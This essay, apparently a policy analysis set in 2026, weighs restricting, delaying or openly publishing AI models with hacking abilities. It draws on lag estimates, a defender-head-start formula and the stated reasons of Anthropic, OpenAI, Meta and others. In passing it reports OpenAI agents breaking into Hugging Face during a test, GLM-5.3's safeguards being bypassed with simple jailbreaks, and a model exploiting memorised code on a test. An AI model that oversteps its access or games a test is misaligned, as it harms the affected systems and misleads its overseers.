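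GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Anthropic staff, wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They tested both models on the same 41 browser flaws. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques.

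Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a cheap rival, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So by August, Z.ai had roughly caught up with a closed model from April, while closed models had improved further.

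Estimates of the lag range from about four to seven months. The US standards agency that includes CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American models, according to The Straits Times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of several hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI. For AI abilities in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

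| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| US standards agency, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
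| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model at each time | General abilities | 4 months on average |

Some of these tests may overstate the models' abilities. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Remembered code would help an attacker much less against a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether remembered code makes the lag look too short or only inflates every score.

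A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability between models. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that no human defenders were watching the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra took only a few months. If the current lag holds, anyone with enough hardware could download a model with that ability in the first half of 2027.

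### Did the delay matter?

A delay is valuable if the substitute does much harm when it arrives. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed later that month, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by the argument but was nervous about it. Lambert still expected faster growth in attacks, not a sudden collapse, and noted that finding a flaw is only one step towards harming anyone.

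The evidence from these two months doesn't settle the question. Defenders were using the same kinds of tools to look for flaws, so a rise in published flaws can mean that the defence is working. If attackers caused little damage with GLM-5.3 in September, that may be partly because Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months repairing their software before the model arrived, a head start whose value Lambert doubted.

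### Commey's formula for a head start

Commey's model describes a race with a deadline. A developer gives selected defenders a model and plans to release it to the public later. The defenders benefit only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculates the probability as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The average time is one divided by the rate, so defenders take an average of 0.4 years, or nearly five months, when μ = 2.5, and attackers take an average of three months when λ = 4.

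In the formula, the fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. To derive the formula, Commey multiplies the chance that the defenders finish at a given moment by the chance that the attackers still have no substitute, then adds up the products over the whole window.

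In the paper's example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year (τ = 1). The probability that defenders finish first within the window is only about 0.11. An endless window would barely raise it, to one in nine, because attackers usually finish first.

The next table is an illustration and does not come from Commey's paper. It applies the formula to a four-month window, using AISI's range of lags as the attackers' average wait. The middle row uses a lag of 5.5 months, which makes λ about 2.18.

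| Average time for attackers to get a substitute | Defenders take 4.8 months on average (μ = 2.5) | Defenders take 2.4 months on average (μ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 5.5 months | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 7 months | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Defenders who work twice as fast raise their chance by about 20 percentage points, while the difference between open models being four or seven months behind changes it by less than 10. In this range, spending money on testing and installing repairs would probably improve safety more than putting the same effort into lengthening the lag. A two-week window, like the one GPT-5.6 had and the one Z.ai allowed before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, would give slower defenders only about a 9% chance and faster ones about 17%.

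Real defenders may be slower than either column assumes, as the backlog of reports to open-source maintainers suggests. Attackers can also exploit the repairs, because open-source projects often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone can study the correction to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required a victim only to visit a web page.

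The formula probably understates the value of a short window when the substitute is a rival's release. Commey assumes that attackers are equally likely to get a substitute at any moment, however long they have waited. With an average wait of 5.5 months, they have about a one-in-six chance of getting one in the first month. That fits theft or resold access, which can happen on the first day, as it did with Mythos Preview, but a rival that is five months behind is unlikely to catch up in one. If the substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, it would miss the four-month window, and the chances in the middle row would rise from 0.42 to 0.57 and from 0.63 to 0.81.

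A more serious problem is that the release-date lag does not measure how long a particular attacker needs. A well-funded group might steal a model months before an open version exists, while a poorer group might be unable to afford to run the open version until long after its release. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. Commey therefore reports AISI's figures but does not use them to set the attackers' rate.

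### When restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Defenders who are not on the developer's list also have to look for substitutes, and they may be slower at it than skilled attackers. A hospital, for example, won't buy resold access from a stranger or run a stolen model, and it may not have the staff or hardware to run an open one. Commey's main result is that if attackers get a substitute faster than these defenders do, a restriction leaves the attackers with more time to use the capability than the defenders. If the defenders are faster, it leaves them with more time.

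In Commey's model, a group's expected gain from a public release is the AI's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. The baseline assumes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and excluded defenders about 1.43. After a year, the attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking one and the defenders a 50% chance. If the AI were equally useful to both, releasing it would help the defenders more.

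Commey also gives examples where release helps attackers more than defenders. If attackers take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders take eight months, releasing a model adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected ability after one year as to defenders', because most defenders would have had a substitute by then. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, they can gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attacking than for defending.

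Safeguards on hosted models can also delay defenders, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators after the July 2026 break-in. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, they turned to GLM-5.2, an open model that many people feared attackers would use. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Commey cautions against concluding too much from this, since nobody compared how the investigation would have gone with a hosted model whose safeguards allowed the work.

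Restricting a model has even less effect on an attacker who already has an equivalent one, such as a state with its own, but it can still deprive defenders of a tool. On Commey's account, the restriction would then be justified only if it prevented enough misuse by other people to outweigh the loss to defenders.

### Casual misusers

Those other people are mostly casual misusers, who would not steal weights, distill a model or buy access from a criminal. If they can't get a tool easily, many of them do without it. In Commey's model they find substitutes at a rate close to zero, so nearly all the capability they get from an open release is new to them. This is the strongest argument for restriction in Commey's framework, and it doesn't depend on delaying skilled attackers.

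Safeguards that a skilled attacker will strip out can still be worth publishing with an open model because they prevent casual misuse. Commey weighs that benefit against the trouble they cause legitimate users. If the model is only occasionally misused and its safeguards often block defenders, publishing it without them could be better.

How well this applies depends on how easy the substitutes are to use. Most casual misusers would probably wait for a simple hacking tool, but people who want fake nudes are much less likely to wait, because free nudifying websites are easy to find. Commey's formula is also of little use for image tools, where there is hardly any defensive work to speed up. A better measure for them would be how many users turn to a substitute after a refusal.

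### How far the results depend on the inputs

Commey also compares four policies: keeping a model under the developer's control, giving defenders a window before public release, immediately publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. The calculation combines the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for publishing weights, which nobody can recall. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as how much casual misuse a release would cause and how quickly each side finds substitutes.

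Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages reflect the ranges the paper chose and, as Commey points out, are not probabilities that a policy is right. Keeping control was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them, close to the 33.4% for publishing with safeguards.

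The share of cases that favored keeping control depended most visibly on casual misuse. It was 2.5% in the quarter of cases where a release would cause the least casual misuse and 38.2% in the quarter where it would cause the most. The assumed benefits of openness mattered at least as much as how fast attackers find substitutes. So two people could agree that open models are five months behind and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish one, because they expect different numbers of new misusers or different benefits to everyone else.

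In the baseline case, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, but it was only slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation because the model capped the window at two years and the result was close to that limit. A 1.72-year window would also be far longer than the lead any developer has held recently.

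Nobody has measured most of the inputs. Commey lists the time skilled attackers need to get a substitute, the time defenders need to turn access into installed protection, and the number of attackers who could act only because of a public release. Developers with restricted-access programmes could supply some of this data by recording when each partner received access, when it finished its repairs and how many of its legitimate requests the safeguards blocked. Commey also recommends that they reconsider a restriction whenever a foreign rival publishes new model weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, or the promised repairs fail to appear.

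## How have developers justified restricting, withdrawing or releasing?

Nobody has measured most of the inputs to Commey's model, so developers have had to rely on judgement. They have often published their reasons, either in a safety policy written before the AI model existed or in an essay after the decision. The policies explain less than one might expect. For example, Anthropic's best-known restriction, on Claude Mythos Preview, went beyond what its policy required.

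### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on its tests of Mythos Preview, the company restricted the model largely because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic thought a general release could speed up attacks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles models that could cause a catastrophe. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to restrict access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the main text helps explain why. The risk analysis under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks of these kinds remained low. The analysis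 did not cover hacking by users, which was the main reason for the restriction.

People outside the company disagreed about what the footnote meant. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one side took it as a sign that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might mean only that the model posed a specific threat, which called for a limited release, rather than the general danger the policy was about. The commenter's reading fits the system card better, but the critics still have a point about the future, because a company can end a restriction whenever it likes if no rule requires it. Another post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that Anthropic breached the policy in a smaller way, by not publishing its discussion of the model's risks when the policy required it.

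Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an October post on X that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards were ready (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. Caution probably caused less than four months of delay, since Anthropic's own staff began using an early version only on February 24 and any release needs some weeks of testing. But Anthropic does seem to have lost some of its lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, weeks before the public could use Fable 5, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people considered GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

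The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through decisions like this one. But he thinks other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced several of them, which would make the sacrifice less impressive. For example, a company without enough computing power to serve a large model widely gives up little by limiting it.

### OpenAI's measures for Astra

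OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 followed from a written rule. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sorts models by their dangerous abilities. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over hacking risks.

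OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra wherever security did not meet a stricter standard. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had also paused the trial-and-error stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Besides misuse, OpenAI was guarding against what its models might do without a malicious user, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. The company wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone increased the computing power used by the monitored work by roughly 20%.

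OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical and announced that OpenAI would release it anyway because it now judged the safeguards sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provided a further check beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

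OpenAI went from saying it "cannot rule out" the danger to calling its safeguards "sufficient" in 25 days. It judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, mostly with its own tests. Its limits have changed over the years. The first two rows of this table draw on Fortune (2025).

| Date | What OpenAI would release |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Nothing above "medium" risk |
| April 2025 | "High" risk models with appropriate safeguards, and possibly a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model |
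| September 2026 | Astra, a Critical model, with safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |

The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rule rated a model with its safeguards in place, whereas the newer levels describe what the model can do without them. Still, a company that sets its own limits can revise them just as they begin to matter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because much of it dated from when the dangers were theoretical.

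Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that a pause should last as long as it takes to meet a reasonable standard. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but told Axios that the pause's length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour. OpenAI was still willing to stop a release after the first Astra had gone on sale. On September 28 it halted the rollout of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

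### Anthropic's pause in November

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause because the safeguards described in its risk report were good enough. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had since decided on two delays, which news reports tended to conflate. Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve its classifiers against misuse. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

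The second delay bears more directly on misuse. It resembles the June decision to wait for better safeguards before releasing Fable 5, except that Anthropic now had a classifier system in public use and found it inadequate for the next step. Amodei called the delays "costly" without giving a figure. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he described six weeks as "very substantial" when leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, which is probably the most concrete sacrifice anyone has published.

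In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) justifies accepting such costs by describing a "race to the top", in which one company's caution can spread to others. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

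Amodei rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out that it wasn't. If Anthropic's best practice is inadequate, Mowshowitz argues, persuading rivals to match it does not justify pushing them to go faster.

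Anthropic also set the standard that its classifiers failed, and it will decide when they pass. The public can, however, see whether Anthropic releases a new model. It is harder to tell what the pause has kept from anyone so far, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before announcing the pause.

### Releasing widely and correcting

OpenAI has usually argued for releasing each model to the public fairly early, in steps small enough to correct. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out this argument in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued that a developer cannot foresee how people will use or abuse a model, so it has to learn from real use. Gradual releases also give governments and the public time to adapt, which a sudden jump would not. Altman allowed that the plan might have to change if releases began to help malicious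 people too much.

By April 2026 Altman was also suggesting that some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. He did so in a podcast interview described in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), where he said that OpenAI would err towards broader release.

The argument that developers learn from release is strong for hosted models. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for months without producing a report like Amazon's, which came two days after Fable 5's public release. OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

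But the people who suffer from the mistakes did not agree to help the company learn. Correction also works much better for some harms than others. A developer can fix a chatbot's manner in a few days, while the women whose pictures Grok altered cannot get those pictures back. And each step has to be a small increase in what the model can do, however often the company releases one. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI did not use a wide release of its full hacking abilities to learn what would happen. By September, Altman and Amodei disagreed mostly about how many people to trust and how soon.

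### Publishing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot correct them afterwards, so it needs a different argument. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known one in July 2024 in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, released with the language model Llama 3.1. Much of his argument was commercial. He wrote that customers wanted to fine-tune their own models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, and that Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not rely on selling access to them.

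Zuckerberg also argued that open models were safer. If everyone had the same generation of AI, he said, governments and large companies could keep a lone criminal in check by running far more of it. He thought closing the models would not stop China, because its spies could steal the model files, which fit on a portable drive. It would mainly deprive universities, small firms and allied countries of access.

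Zuckerberg's letter argues that large institutions can use their greater computing power to defend against smaller bad actors. This fits spam and hacking reasonably well, but it does not help a woman whose colleague is making fake nudes of her at home, since no amount of computing power would undo the picture. The letter's argument about theft is that a government might get a closed model anyway, but most people who misuse AI are not working for a government. The letter would therefore justify releasing a model mainly useful to states and large firms more easily than one that appeals to casual misusers.

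Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later, in a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish openly. Critics can reasonably suspect that Meta's commercial interests had changed along with the risks. Meta could apply the new position only to models it had not yet published.

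Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had removed hacking material from parts of the model's training because it did not want to extend the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. Moonshot AI's position is more careful than Zuckerberg's in 2024 because it accepts that, in hacking, releasing a better model to the public may do net harm.

It is unclear what would count as meeting the aim. If the frontier means the best model anywhere, an open developer several months behind the leading American companies meets the aim without doing anything. A stricter test would compare the model with what people can already download. Moonshot's published comparison was with an unfiltered version of the same model, so to apply the stricter test Moonshot would also have to test the strongest open rivals, such as GLM-5.3, under the same conditions.

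### Blaming the users

Elon Musk first responded to the misuse of Grok with a laughing emoji and a warning that users would be held responsible for any illegal content they made. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the user chooses the victim and writes the request, many countries already outlaw the resulting content, and hardly anyone blames a camera maker for a photograph.

OpenAI has relied on a milder form of the same idea. Fortune reported that in 2025 the company decided to address the risk of models manipulating the public mainly through its terms of service. These restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and OpenAI monitors for violations after release.

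The comparison with a camera fails for a hosted model because a camera maker never sees the photograph, while the host's own computers receive each request and produce the picture. Other companies' chatbots refused such requests, so refusing was possible. Punishing users also requires identifying them and happens after the victim has been hurt. Within two weeks Musk's companies had changed what Grok would do, a tacit admission that warning users had not been enough.

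The argument is stronger for open weights, but only because the developer has so few other options. Someone running a model at home may be the only person who knows what it is producing, so the main remaining deterrents to misuse are the law and the fear of being caught.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Many opponents of restriction grant that a model is dangerous but call it futile to hold it back, since a rival will soon release something similar. There is good evidence for this. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at exploiting browser flaws, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August. The argument is even stronger against a pause in development. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that it is easy to work out what a pause would need but hard to get rival states to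 commit to it. Anthropic partly agrees. According to Fudan University's summary of the company's June report on pausing, one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less, because it would fall behind while the others carried on.

Limiting who may use a finished model differs from pausing development because it can help without anyone else's agreement. Glasswing's partners could repair their software whatever Z.ai was planning. A pause mostly gives the company time for its own safety work, and how much others benefit depends on what rivals do in that time.

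Even if a rival would release a similar model anyway, withholding the first one also delays access and changes who gets it. A skilled group may have a substitute within months, but many casual users will never look for one. The rival's release date also depends partly on the first company's choice. Distillation requires answers from the model being copied, so keeping a model from the public denies most rivals that material, though GLM-5.3 shows that they can get close by other means.

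Companies that believe the futility argument can make it true by acting on it. The clearest example is OpenAI's 2025 framework, which allowed the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause, which also required the company to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

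There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a careful competitor that refuses to sell anything comparable may lose its customers to that company without making anybody safer. Writing the exception down is also more honest than promising never to make one and then doing so.

This exception becomes a problem when several companies have it. Suppose three developers each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. One misjudges a model and releases it with weak protection. The second may then relax its own safeguards, and the third can point to two precedents. Each can truthfully say that its own release added little danger, although together they have removed the protection. Someone also has to decide what counts as "similar". People argued for months about whether GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking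 as Mythos Preview, and a company that wanted to release would have a reason to settle such an argument early.

A better clause would take effect only if independent testers confirmed that the rival's model was equivalent for the specific harm and that ordinary people could get it. It would also lapse if the rival restored its safeguards. There is no sign that OpenAI used its clause for Astra. OpenAI justified the release by the quality of its own safeguards, although Anthropic had been offering a similar type of model since June.

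Anthropic has gone further in loosening its written commitments. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complains that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy abandons Anthropic's promise to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and paused its releases under that version. So far the views of the people in charge have mattered more than the policy's wording, which is reassuring only while those people stay and keep the same views.

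### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people doubt that the danger was as great as developers claimed. Altman compared Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and others recalled that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. In September, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to bend regulation in its favour.

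Anthropic gave its partners $100 million of free use, rather than charging them that amount as Altman's joke implied. The partners would pay high prices once the free use ran out, so the programme could still become good business. Within weeks, Altman's own company, OpenAI, was limiting a hacking model to vetted defenders.

The sceptics had better evidence about the model itself. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites a critic who pointed out that the attack on Firefox worked only with certain security features switched off and relied on flaws that an earlier Claude model had found. It also cites Hugging Face's chief executive, who reported that small, cheap open models "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised.

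That last test is weaker than it sounds because pointing a model at a known flaw removes the hardest part of the job, finding the flaw among millions of lines of harmless code. A fair test would give the small models whole programs without hints and count the real flaws they found and the false alarms they raised.

Independent testing soon confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable, as Anthropic had claimed, but in April nobody outside the company could confirm that it was as dangerous as the announcement implied. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AISI, called the model a step up from earlier ones. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarised the institute's finding that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.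 It took over the whole simulated company network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* emphasised that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The November delay is a harder case because outsiders had nothing to test. The blog Tech Trenches makes the sharpest charge in *Same Song, New Ticker*, arguing that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the start of training and nobody outside will see the new one. In October, Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Eleven days after the shares began trading, it presented the same delay as an example of responsible leadership. The shares rose about 7% that morning, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release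 of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour. A company can get into legal trouble for false statements to investors, so the delay was probably real, as Tech Trenches concedes. The rise in the share price is poor evidence of motive, because funds that track a major index had to buy the stock that day. The rise does suggest that investors did not see six weeks as a serious loss, and Amodei's description of the cost would be more convincing if it included a figure. Anthropic could answer the complaint about dates fairly easily, because one of the outside evaluators already working inside the company could confirm when training was due to start, when it did start, and what had changed in between.

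A company's warning can be both true and good for its business. A restriction can protect people only if the warning is true, so tests of the model matter more than evidence about timing and share prices. The company's motives matter more when it asks for laws.

Amodei wants the US Congress to require risk assessments, government or licensed testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford all this much more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so they would affect few small developers, but those few are the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear.

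The strongest evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress and that became public in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed something stronger, writing that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. The draft was lenient to everyone, including Anthropic, so it fits better with a company that wanted light rules for itself while speaking publicly about heavy ones than with a company hoping to burden its rivals. Anthropic has since promised to revise the part about state law. If it publishes a new text that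 matches Amodei's essay and lobbies for it, the charge will be much weaker.
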